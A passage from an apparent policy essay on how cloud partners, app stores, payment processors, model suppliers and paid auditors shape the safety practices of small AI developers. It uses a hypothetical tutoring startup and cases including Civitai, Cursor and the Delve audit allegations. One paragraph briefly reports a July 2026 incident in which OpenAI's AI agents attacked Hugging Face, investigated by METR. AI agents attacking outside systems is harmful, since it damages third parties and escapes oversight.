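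Some of the agreements in the FTC's study gave cloud companies the right to present themselves as the developer's partner, mainly to attract customers. Having its name on the product also makes it harder for a cloud company to avoid blame, which gives it more reason to be careful.

Shazeer's career suggests that a large company can be more cautious than a startup's founder. Before he returned to Google, he said publicly that it had become too risk-averse in developing AI. But he was describing how Google treated its own products, and it may be less cautious with a startup's.

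There is more documentary evidence of commercial pressure. One cloud company said its "core ask" in negotiations was to get models and updates at the same time as they appeared elsewhere. According to one of the companies in the study, a developer intended to put launches on cloud partners' platforms ahead of its own service. These documents concern when and where customers would get a model. A safety test can delay that access, but the documents don't show that anyone skipped a test.

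The cloud partner may also be a competitor. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop models themselves, and one noted that its partner still felt "competitive threat" from it. Some had access to information that could help them build rival products, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. If Pellam's founders thought their cloud partner was building a language tutor, they might release the picture feature early to stay ahead, even if the partner had told them to take their time.

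A small developer's ability to resist this pressure depends partly on how easily it can find processors elsewhere. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed computing in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. Developers reported waiting months for AI chips that year. The FTC staff did not know whether the cloud company's supply had since improved. In a similar shortage, Pellam might have no other supplier, and its engineers couldn't start the four-month move until it found one.

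## Conditions set by model suppliers, app stores, hosting sites and payment firms

Pellam also relies on firms that own no part of it, such as the maker of its base model and the two app stores that carry its app. It would also need a hosting site if it published its weights, and a payment firm if schools paid by card. Each of these firms offers conditional access, meaning it supplies a service only while the developer keeps to its terms. The usual penalty for breaking the terms is losing the service, which can be worse than a fine for a ten-person company.

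Model suppliers, app stores, hosting sites and payment firms have informal leverage over small developers through the conditions they set on access to their services. This leverage is easier to trace than the influence of an investor's expected reaction, because these firms write down most of their demands in advance.

### From a supplier's policy to a product

Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, introduced an acceptable use policy, effective 31 July 2025, that prohibited people from generating sexually explicit content with its models. This affected Civitai, a website where people share image models and make pictures with them, because its picture generator offered Stability's models. Civitai told users in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it had looked for a less disruptive solution right up to the deadline. It removed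 Stability's core models from the generator on 30 July to "remain compliant".

The result of the counterfactual test is unusually clear here. Civitai allowed explicit pictures and gave no other reason for removing these models, so it would presumably have kept them under the old policy. Stability's new policy banned only one use of the models, but Civitai removed them from its generator entirely, perhaps because that was easier than checking what each user typed.

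It is less clear whether the change made anyone safer. Civitai's users could still make explicit pictures with other companies' models, and an explicit picture of a fictional adult may not harm anyone.

Suppose the supplier of Pellam's base model had the same kind of clause, banning romantic role-play with children. Pellam downloaded the weights and runs them on rented processors, so the supplier cannot see the tutor's conversations and would probably learn of a breach from a parent or a journalist. It could then send a lawyer's letter, but it could not switch the model off. If Pellam instead sent each learner's message to the supplier's computers for an answer, the supplier could inspect the messages and end access within minutes. Pellam could appeal only if the contract or the supplier allowed it.

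### What each kind of firm looks for

Model suppliers' terms restrict how people use a model and also protect the supplier's business. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs.

App store rules focus more on what reaches users. Apple's review guidelines require apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, let users report it and let them block abusive users. In early 2024, Google Play began requiring apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

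Hosting sites set rules for the files developers upload and the sample pictures that go with them. Payment firms look at the kind of business they serve. Under rules Mastercard introduced in 2021, banks had to make sure that sites selling adult content checked the age and identity of the people shown, reviewed material before publishing it and dealt with complaints within seven working days.

| Firm | What it can see | Risks its terms tend to cover | Risks they tend to leave out |
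|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Every request, if it runs the model; very little if the developer downloaded the weights | Forbidden uses and copying of the model | How long the developer tests its product |
| App store | The app and its description at each update | Offensive output and content unsuitable for children | Harm that builds up over weeks of private chat |
| Hosting site | The file, its description and sample output | Models made for banned content | What people do with the file after downloading it |
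| Payment firm | The website, refunds and customers' complaints | Sexual content, images of real people and illegal sales | Bad advice, weak security and hasty releases |

These terms mostly affect one of Pellam's six safety decisions, the one on content restrictions. All four firms would probably miss the conversation in which a character encouraged a learner to hurt herself. Google's rule would at least give the learner a button to report it, but her report would go to Pellam.

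An app store can delay a release over safety concerns. In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had blocked an update to BlueMail, an email app from a small company called Blix, because a new feature used OpenAI's technology to write messages. Apple worried that children might see unsuitable text, and wanted Blix to filter the output or restrict the app to people aged 17 and over. Blix complained that Apple had let similar apps through. Apple approved the update soon afterwards, once Blix had assured it that the app moderated content.

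It is unclear from the reporting whether Blix built new moderation for Apple or described what it already had. Apple changed a safeguard only if Blix built something new; otherwise, it changed the release date and obtained a promise. In both cases, Apple was judging a feature it could try for itself, and Blix, a small company, had to respond before it could release the feature.

### Civitai and its card processor

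Civitai's dispute with payment firms is the best-documented case of this kind. Civitai's position is much closer to Pellam's than OpenAI's or Anthropic's is. It had venture funding from Andreessen Horowitz, and in May 2025 it told users it had "months of runway", meaning enough cash to operate for months.

404 Media, a technology news outlet, reported that Stripe, a large payment processor, was handling payments for Civitai and a similar site called Mage, even though Stripe's published rules prohibited adult content. Stripe later added wording about AI-generated content to those rules, but 404 Media found that it was still serving both sites.

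By April 2025 the AI site Civitai was under pressure from payment processors to change what it allowed. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes, along with pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. It also stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people, and made that content harder to find.

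Civitai told users on 20 May 2025 that its card processor would leave in three days (*Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*). The processor left on 22 May, a day early and, by Civitai's account, without warning. Users could no longer start memberships or buy Buzz, the currency they spend to generate images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

After losing its payment processor, Civitai kept the new rules in the hope of finding another. When some users asked why it didn't restore the old rules, Civitai replied that it had needed the changes just to start talks with specialist processors, which accept businesses that others consider risky, and that reversing them would end those talks.

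The largest change came in the same week, when Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, that it would remove every model and image of a real person. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, even in pictures suitable for children. A drawing of Indiana Jones had to be removed if it looked like Harrison Ford.

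Civitai also blamed new laws, including the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also cites both payment firms and legislation. Both may have contributed, but the Take It Down Act covers nonconsensual intimate images, so it can't explain a ban on harmless fan art. The one-week deadline also points to the payment firms.

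Nearly all of this information comes from Civitai, which had a reason to blame outsiders for rules its users hated. But the company also admitted that its April concessions had failed to keep its payment processor, an embarrassing detail it had no obvious reason to invent.

Civitai expected card payments to return in June, but they returned in October, on a separate site. Civitai (2025) announced that this site, Civitai Green, would have no sexual content, take cards and use its own type of Buzz, Civitai's currency. The original site would stay "freedom-first", and its users could still generate sexual images by paying with a different type of Buzz. The card companies' conditions had led Civitai to divide its product between two sites, while the ban on depicting real people had removed dangerous content.

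### Where the models went

People who had already downloaded the models still had them, and many looked for another host. In July 2025, journalists found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

That month Tensor.Art, a smaller competitor of Civitai that let users import models from it, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic content and depictions of real celebrities. In a statement quoted by 404 Media (2025), Tensor.Art said the import feature had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai, and cited mandatory requirements from credit card organisations and regulators. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that people who made models for such content were running out of easy places to host them.

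The pressure also reached at least one other site that the content had moved to. It probably made models of real people harder for casual users to find, which matters if much of the abuse comes from people who would not go to much trouble to find them. Nobody appears to have measured whether fewer people became victims.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

If distributors and suppliers use their power to protect the public, we would expect them to withdraw access when a product becomes more dangerous and restore it when the danger falls. Two events in 2026 partly test this. Both involve large companies, but many small developers use the same suppliers and sites.

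Cursor is a program that helps people write code with AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. Its contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

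Cursor's product had not become riskier, but OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms of service. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would use its next model, Astra, which it refused to supply to Cursor at all.

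It is reasonable to consider an owner's record when deciding whom to trust with a powerful model. But xAI's violation, training its own models on OpenAI's outputs, mainly hurts OpenAI. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts. That arrangement makes sense if OpenAI distrusted SpaceX, but it would have done little to stop a programmer who wanted to misuse the models.

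There was also a commercial explanation, since OpenAI has its own coding product, Codex. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Cursor could have operated without them, but Pellam has only one base model and would have to rebuild its tutor on another if it lost access.

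OpenAI did not carry out the threat. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement contains stronger protections covering how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

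The threat may have led to real safeguards. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies, which fits that explanation, but it has not said what the protections are. Clubic's French report *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. Clubic found nothing to confirm them. The owner OpenAI distrusted in August is still the owner, so without details of the protections there is little reason to treat the episode as a safety measure that worked.

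Clauses like the one in Cursor's contract could matter more to a small developer that needs a buyer. A publisher might hesitate to buy Pellam if Pellam's model supplier could cancel its contract as soon as the sale went through.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and many small developers find their base models there and publish their own. In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that developers would not have to use its chips.

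The announcement is mostly about openness and choice of hardware. It lists safety among several things Nvidia's engineers could help improve, but doesn't specify which models the site will refuse to host. Outside observers also focused on competition. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) discusses whether Nvidia would steer developers towards its own products. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

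Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the companies still expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Until then, the purchase can't show how a new owner would treat a dangerous model. Nvidia's promise to support models from every builder may make it reluctant to remove one, particularly a competitor's, since the competitor could call the removal unfair. But Nvidia has a far bigger reputation to lose than Hugging Face if the site hosts something that causes a disaster.

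### Can private terms fill gaps in the law?

One argument for having distributors do more is that they can act faster than legislators. Civitai began removing models of real people within days of learning what its prospective payment partners required, while the EU's ban on systems for making intimate images of people without their consent came in 2026. Another is that a single app store rule applies to thousands of developers that no frontier-AI law covers.

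Conditions set by distributors work well only if distributors can see the risk, they suffer losses from an incident roughly in proportion to the harm it does, and developers cannot easily switch to a distributor with looser conditions.

Distributors can detect some risks easily. An app store reviewer, for example, can ask an app's image generator for a nude and look at the result. But companies don't always act on what they can see. Stripe kept processing Civitai's payments even though Stripe's rules and Civitai's website were both public. A short review also can't reveal some dangers, such as a tutor that becomes manipulative after a month of daily conversation.

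The costs match the harm less well. Suppose an app store keeps 15% of Pellam's sales of $40,000 a month, or $72,000 a year (treating the two stores as one). If *f* is that income, *p* the yearly chance of a scandal and *B* what the scandal would cost the store, a store that cares only about money should remove the app when

$$p \times B > f$$

If a scandal has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the store $10 million, the expected cost is $100,000, and the store should remove Pellam. If Pellam sold a hundred times as much with the same chance of a scandal, the store would earn $7.2 million a year and should keep Pellam. The formula does not include harm to learners. If the tutor harms fifty of them and no newspaper finds out, *B* is zero and the store has no financial reason to act.

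Suppliers may be less patient with small developers because a firm that loses almost nothing by dropping a customer has little reason to negotiate. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, then an extension and a new contract, while Civitai's payment processor left before the date Civitai had announced. The two suppliers had different reasons for leaving, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

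How easily a developer can switch providers depends on the service. A company that changes card processors still has to deal with the same few card networks, which is why Civitai spent months looking for a new processor. Hosting is much easier to replace, and people who had uploaded models to Civitai could move their files to Tensor.Art or Hugging Face. Payment firms therefore have strong influence over a business but less over the models distributed through it.

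Critics object that private firms shouldn't make such rules. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that payment firms have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, and that pressure on Itch.io, a site for independent games, damages art. The firms' rules also lack the checks that apply to laws, which legislatures have to publish and defend and courts can strike down. The public learned of the payment firms' demands on Civitai only through Civitai's notices, which don't name the processor or quote its demands. Affected artists, such as one who drew Harrison Ford in a hat, had nobody to appeal to.

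The usual reply is that a firm may choose its customers, and that waiting for a law would have left real people exposed. This argument is persuasive for sexual images of identifiable people. According to the same article, people did use some of Civitai's models to create such images and cause harm. The argument is much weaker for pictures of hypnosis, because it is hard to say whom the rule protects. The EU's ban would not cover harmless fan art, which shows that a narrower rule is possible. Civitai said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent so that it could restore some of the models.

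Payment firms could answer part of the objection while keeping their rules by publishing their demands, giving reasons and a fixed period of notice, and letting developers contest a decision before the service ends. Small developers would gain the most, because they can't afford to lose card payments for five months while they find out what the next processor requires.

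## Compliance providers and the independence of paid auditors

The schools Pellam hopes to sell to want an auditor's report on how it protects pupils' data. They can't inspect Pellam's servers, so they rely on an auditor that Pellam chooses and pays. The report may lead Pellam to change how it works, or it may only give the schools a document to file.

Compliance providers sell several different services:

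| Service | Who usually pays | What the provider examines | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance software | The developer | Nothing independently; it collects policies, settings and screenshots | An organised file of evidence, and often a public page listing security measures |
| Audit | The developer | Whether the company's controls exist and work as it describes | A report with the auditor's opinion |
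| Certification | The developer | Whether the company's procedures meet a published standard, such as ISO 27001 on information security or ISO 42001 on managing AI | A certificate that expires |
| Model evaluation | The developer, a charity or a government | What the model does when testers try to make it fail | Test results |
| Insurance | The developer | How likely a covered loss is, and how large | A promise of money after the loss |

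Suppose one of Pellam's characters tends to encourage distressed learners to hurt themselves. Before release, model evaluators could pose as such a learner and read the character's replies. Compliance software would store Pellam's policy on incidents, an auditor might check that staff log complaints, and a certifier might check that somebody is responsible for AI risks. The policy, the complaint log and the assignment of responsibility could all be in order while the character still encouraged learners to hurt themselves.

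### What a SOC 2 report covers

The report most American business customers ask for is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). A licensed accounting firm writes it under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes it as an evaluation of a company's internal controls over security, availability and privacy. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but large customers often won't buy software without one.

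The company first describes its own controls. Pellam might state that only two engineers can open pupils' chat records, that staff who leave lose their accounts within a day, and that a second engineer reviews every code change. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether these controls suited their purpose on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

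Auditors test samples. If Pellam made 300 code changes and skipped the review for 15 of them, an auditor who picks 25 at random has about a one in four chance of missing all 15. A report can therefore be clean despite some failures, even if everyone involved is honest.

A clean SOC 2 report is compatible with far worse behaviour by the model. The harmful conversation breaks none of Pellam's stated controls. Nobody opened a record without permission, and a second engineer may have reviewed the change that caused the problem. SOC 2 has an optional category on whether a system processes data accurately and as intended, but the company sets the objectives that the auditor tests against. The audit would cover how Pellam's characters treat distressed learners only if Pellam chose an objective about it.

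Information security is still part of safety. Good controls can stop a thief from copying chat records or a dismissed employee from removing a content filter. But they protect Pellam's system whether or not it is safe to talk to.

Mondaq advises anyone relying on a SOC 2 report to ask which systems it covers, when they were tested, and what has changed since. These questions matter particularly for AI products. If Pellam replaced its base model in June, a report covering January to March would still look current to a school in September, even though the characters might behave quite differently.

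### Real controls and bought paperwork

A compliance provider can change what a small company does. Suppose a school wants a Type 2 report from Pellam by 1 September, covering at least three months, and the auditor needs August to write it. Pellam's controls must be working by 1 May, so the founders finally encrypt the staff's laptops and close the account of a contractor who left last year. They do this partly because the school wants the report and partly because they expect the auditor to be strict. They wouldn't have bothered if they had known the auditor would overlook both problems.

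The work can also take time from other safety work. If the engineers who would have tested the picture feature spend those weeks collecting screenshots, the audit may improve Pellam's security but leave its characters less safe. A larger company could give the two jobs to different people.

A company can end up with paperwork instead of controls. Pellam could download a policy that promises yearly recovery drills, adopt it and never hold a drill. This may be worse than having no policy, since a school that reads it may not ask for the drill results. The risk is greatest when a provider markets itself on speed, because a company can adopt a ready-made document in minutes but needs months to change how ten people work.

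### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American compliance-software company that promised to make clients compliant in days. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023. It went through Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, and raised $32 million in July 2025 in a round led by the venture firm Insight Partners.

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve of fraud (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). The author claims to work for a former client and to have investigated Delve with people at other clients. They had all received an email in December saying that Delve had left their confidential audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The article names several AI companies among Delve's clients, including Lovable and Bland.

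DeepDelver describes a platform that allegedly offered ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks, all of which clients could accept with a click. The author's company could publish a page listing its security measures before it had done any work. The page claimed that testers had tried to break into the company's systems, when the company had only run an automated scan.

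Delve has denied wrongdoing. The main allegations and its replies are as follows:

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had nearly the same text, apart from the client's name, logo and signature | Overlap is normal, because compliance platforms give clients a fixed set of standard controls |
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and the audit firms signed them | Delve doesn't issue reports; it passes information to independent, accredited auditors |
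| Delve supplied fabricated evidence | Its templates are "starting points only", which clients must review and finalise |
| The "US-based" auditors were Indian firms operating behind American shell companies | Clients can choose their own auditor |

The count of 493 and the replies about auditors come from Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), an Italian news item that summarises the accusations. *The Delve Scandal*, a newsletter from the business magazine Inc., reports that DeepDelver compared leaked reports and found the same wording about how well a certain security procedure worked. It also quotes the rebuttal Delve published on 20 March.

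Delve's explanation is plausible for part of each report, because two hundred startups that use the same cloud company and the same template will describe their passwords and backups in much the same way. It is less plausible for the part where the auditor records what it tested and found, because companies fail in different ways. Mondaq suggests that a reader should be curious about "zero incidents" across hundreds of organisations. Even if each company had only a 1% chance of an incident in the period, the chance that 494 unrelated companies had none would be about 0.7%. An investigator would need to know which passages match to decide between the two accounts.

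DeepDelver alleges that over 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, and that these firms approved reports without checking them. If so, Delve's software had replaced the audit it was supposed to prepare companies for. AICPA standards require auditors to plan their own tests and reach their own conclusions.

The founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they had studied. In a video on 3 April they blamed a cyberattack. A cyberattack could explain how the documents got out, but it would not show that they were false.

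By then Delve had left Y Combinator, which The Tech calls a removal and Kocalar described as "parting ways". UDLAP Observatorio Global, a Mexican university's news digest, summarises a TechCrunch report of 4 April in which Delve said it had removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free new audits. Kaushik conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. He did not concede fraud, and DeepDelver's accusations are not the findings of a court or regulator. But removing substandard auditors implies that Delve had offered some to its clients.

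At least one AI company, LiteLLM, said it would get certified again through Delve's competitor Vanta and find its own auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. LiteLLM, whose software lets programmers use many different language models, had also just suffered a malware incident, so the scandal may not have been the only reason for the change. The new certification and audit may or may not lead the company to improve its security.

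Clients may have been partly to blame. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because rewriting them would have taken a week and it had nobody to spare. A founder in that position wants a report quickly and has little reason to ask how the auditor produced it so fast.

### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to overlook bad news. Let *R* be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, *a* the increase in the chance of losing the client if the report is honest, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *D* what the discovery would cost the auditor. An auditor who cares only about money will hide a failure if

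$$a \times R > q \times D$$

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10,000 from Pellam over five years, and honestly reporting a failure would make Pellam 50 percentage points more likely to switch auditors. An honest report would therefore cost the auditor $5,000 on average. If a false report has a 1% chance of discovery, and discovery would cost the auditor $300,000, hiding the failure costs only $3,000 on average, so the auditor hides it.

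Pellam has little power over a large audit firm because its fee is so small. But a compliance software company can combine the bargaining power of many small clients. If it sends an auditor 500 clients a year at a profit of $2,000 each, the auditor could lose $1 million a year in profit by annoying it. The auditor could then feel much more pressure to be lenient with Pellam than Pellam could exert alone.

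The argument assumes that clients want a clean report more than an accurate one, but some don't. A founder who is afraid of leaking pupils' records may want the strictest auditor. Readers may also learn which auditors are lenient and ignore their reports, which would drive clients away from those auditors. That can happen only if schools can tell lenient auditors from strict ones, and the alleged Delve reports apparently satisfied clients' customers for months.

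People who evaluate AI models describe similar pressure, even when no fee is involved. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her of the companies they test, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, told a state Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

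Evaluators may need computing as well as access. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This dependence on OpenAI does not show that METR softened its findings. A rule against payment from the company under investigation would not have removed the dependence, and might have made the investigation impossible.

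### The experiment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

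The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the experiment changed it in several ways over two years:

- Factories could no longer choose an auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random fifth of the sites and repeated the measurements.
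- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made up or adjusted their readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not merely replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

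The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Accurate reports changed what factories did because the reports went to a regulator that could punish them. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

In the formula, random assignment reduces *a* nearly to zero, since an angry client can't choose a more lenient auditor next year. Re-checks raise *q*. If a fifth of Pellam's audits had a re-check that always exposed a false report, hiding a failure would cost the auditor $60,000 on average instead of $3,000. But the experiment tested the changes largely together, so it can't show how well any of them would work alone.

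### How far the result applies to AI

The Gujarat result probably applies best to SOC 2. Pellam chooses and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. A second examiner could repeat a random fifth of the checks, such as whether laptops are encrypted or a former employee's account is closed, without knowing anything about language models.

Model behaviour is harder to re-check. Suppose one of Pellam's characters gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations with a distressed learner. An evaluator who tries 500 such conversations has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answer and a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Two honest evaluators could therefore report different results, and an update to the model between their tests would make the reports even harder to compare.

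Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant. No comparable number separates an acceptable AI tutor from a dangerous one, so an evaluator who wants to please a client can choose mild tests instead of falsifying results. A second evaluator who repeated those tests would find nothing wrong.

The factories could not opt out of the new system, because the law required an audit and a regulator received the results. Pellam can decline a voluntary audit if it dislikes the randomly assigned auditor. A school or an app store could insist on random assignment, but Pellam might then prefer a customer that did not require it.

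There are also fewer auditors to assign. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety among the skills an evaluation may need, according to Jefferson Public Radio. An auditor chosen at random from a general list might be independent but unable to understand the product.

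Paying evaluators from a central pool would be easier to copy. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that companies and governments fund such a pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. She compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. A pool would help small developers only if it charged them according to their means, and evaluators would still need the developer's permission to see the model.

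O'Shaughnessy is also concerned that companies assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Factories in Gujarat are a partial counterexample, since their audits were compulsory and they still cut pollution. But even minimal compliance with an emissions limit reduces emissions, whereas an AI company may be able to pass a paperwork test without changing anything users notice.

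### Insurers as inspectors

Because an insurer pays if something goes wrong, it has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks. It can charge careful companies less, refuse to cover a feature, or make outside testing a condition of the policy.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that launched publicly in 2025, has both published a standard for AI agents and offered insurance linked to an audit against it. The standard, AIUC-1, covers areas including security, safety and reliability. Unlike SOC 2, it involves testing how the AI system itself behaves.

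Demand for such policies may grow because ordinary ones cover less. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability insurance. If Pellam's insurer adopted these clauses and a school still required Pellam to have liability cover, Pellam might have to buy an AI policy and accept its conditions.

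Insurers' incentives to prevent harm are also limited, because they pay for losses only up to the policy's limit. Suppose Pellam has $1 million of cover, and a failure in the picture feature would do $20 million of harm. Outside testing for $80,000 would cut the chance of the failure from 2% to 1%. That would save potential victims $200,000 on average but the insurer only $10,000, so an insurer interested only in its own losses wouldn't demand the test.

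Insurers also compete for customers. Serious AI accidents are rare and recent, so an insurer can't easily tell whether its standard is too lax until claims arrive, possibly years later. Meanwhile, a laxer standard may win it more customers. An insurer that both runs the standard and sells the cover therefore has some of the auditor's conflict of interest, though unlike the auditor, it eventually pays part of the cost of accidents.

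### California's rules for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq describes as the first American regulatory framework for AI auditors. The laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited.

AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. A SOC 2 examination that Pellam bought only to satisfy a school would probably fall outside the definition.

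Registered auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not review their own work, including any control they materially designed or operated for the client. For example, a consultant who wrote Pellam's procedure for handling complaints couldn't later audit it.

Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as a forbidden interest. Pellam could still choose its auditor, pay the fee and hire someone else the following year if it disliked the report. The law removes some conflicts of interest, but the auditor would still depend on Pellam for work, and the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove that kind of dependence.

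Accounts of the law's 12-month rule differ, probably because the legislature changed it. Earlier drafts banned auditors from taking a job with a client in the 12 months after an audit, and one also banned them from auditing a client that had employed them in the 12 months before. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* is based on an unfinished version of the bill from March 2026.

The enacted rule covers only past employment and applies to individuals. An audit firm may not assign to Pellam's audit anyone who worked at Pellam in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for, or involvement in, the subject of the audit. A separate rule bars examiners from seeking or accepting a job with Pellam while they are working on the audit. Once their work ends, this law lets them start at Pellam the next day. An examiner who hopes for such a job has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody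 discusses it until the audit is finished.

The auditor's report must state the audit's scope and results, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose important gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it. A school that sees only "independently audited" on Pellam's website would need the full report to learn that the auditor never tested the characters.

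Licensed Californian accountants can meet the independence and reporting requirements by following their profession's standards, including those of the AICPA. DeepDelver accuses Delve's auditors of ignoring AICPA standards, so the value of this option depends on how well the standards are enforced. The state can investigate complaints about other auditors and remove offenders from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem. AB 1405 also prohibits auditors from punishing employees who report violations.

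SB 813 adds a voluntary, more demanding status, that of independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state can grant to an auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept market-rate payment from a company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This prevents Pellam from offering $20,000 for a pass and $5,000 for a fail, but the IVO could still expect more work after a pass.

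IVOs must also report yearly to the state and legislature on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence. The law gives developers some reason to hire an IVO, because if someone sues them over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Mondaq suggests that courts may count the audit in the developer's favour. But a plaintiff could presumably also use any unrepaired fault listed in the report, so a founder worried about lawsuits might look for an auditor who finds little.

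### The executive order and the November proposals

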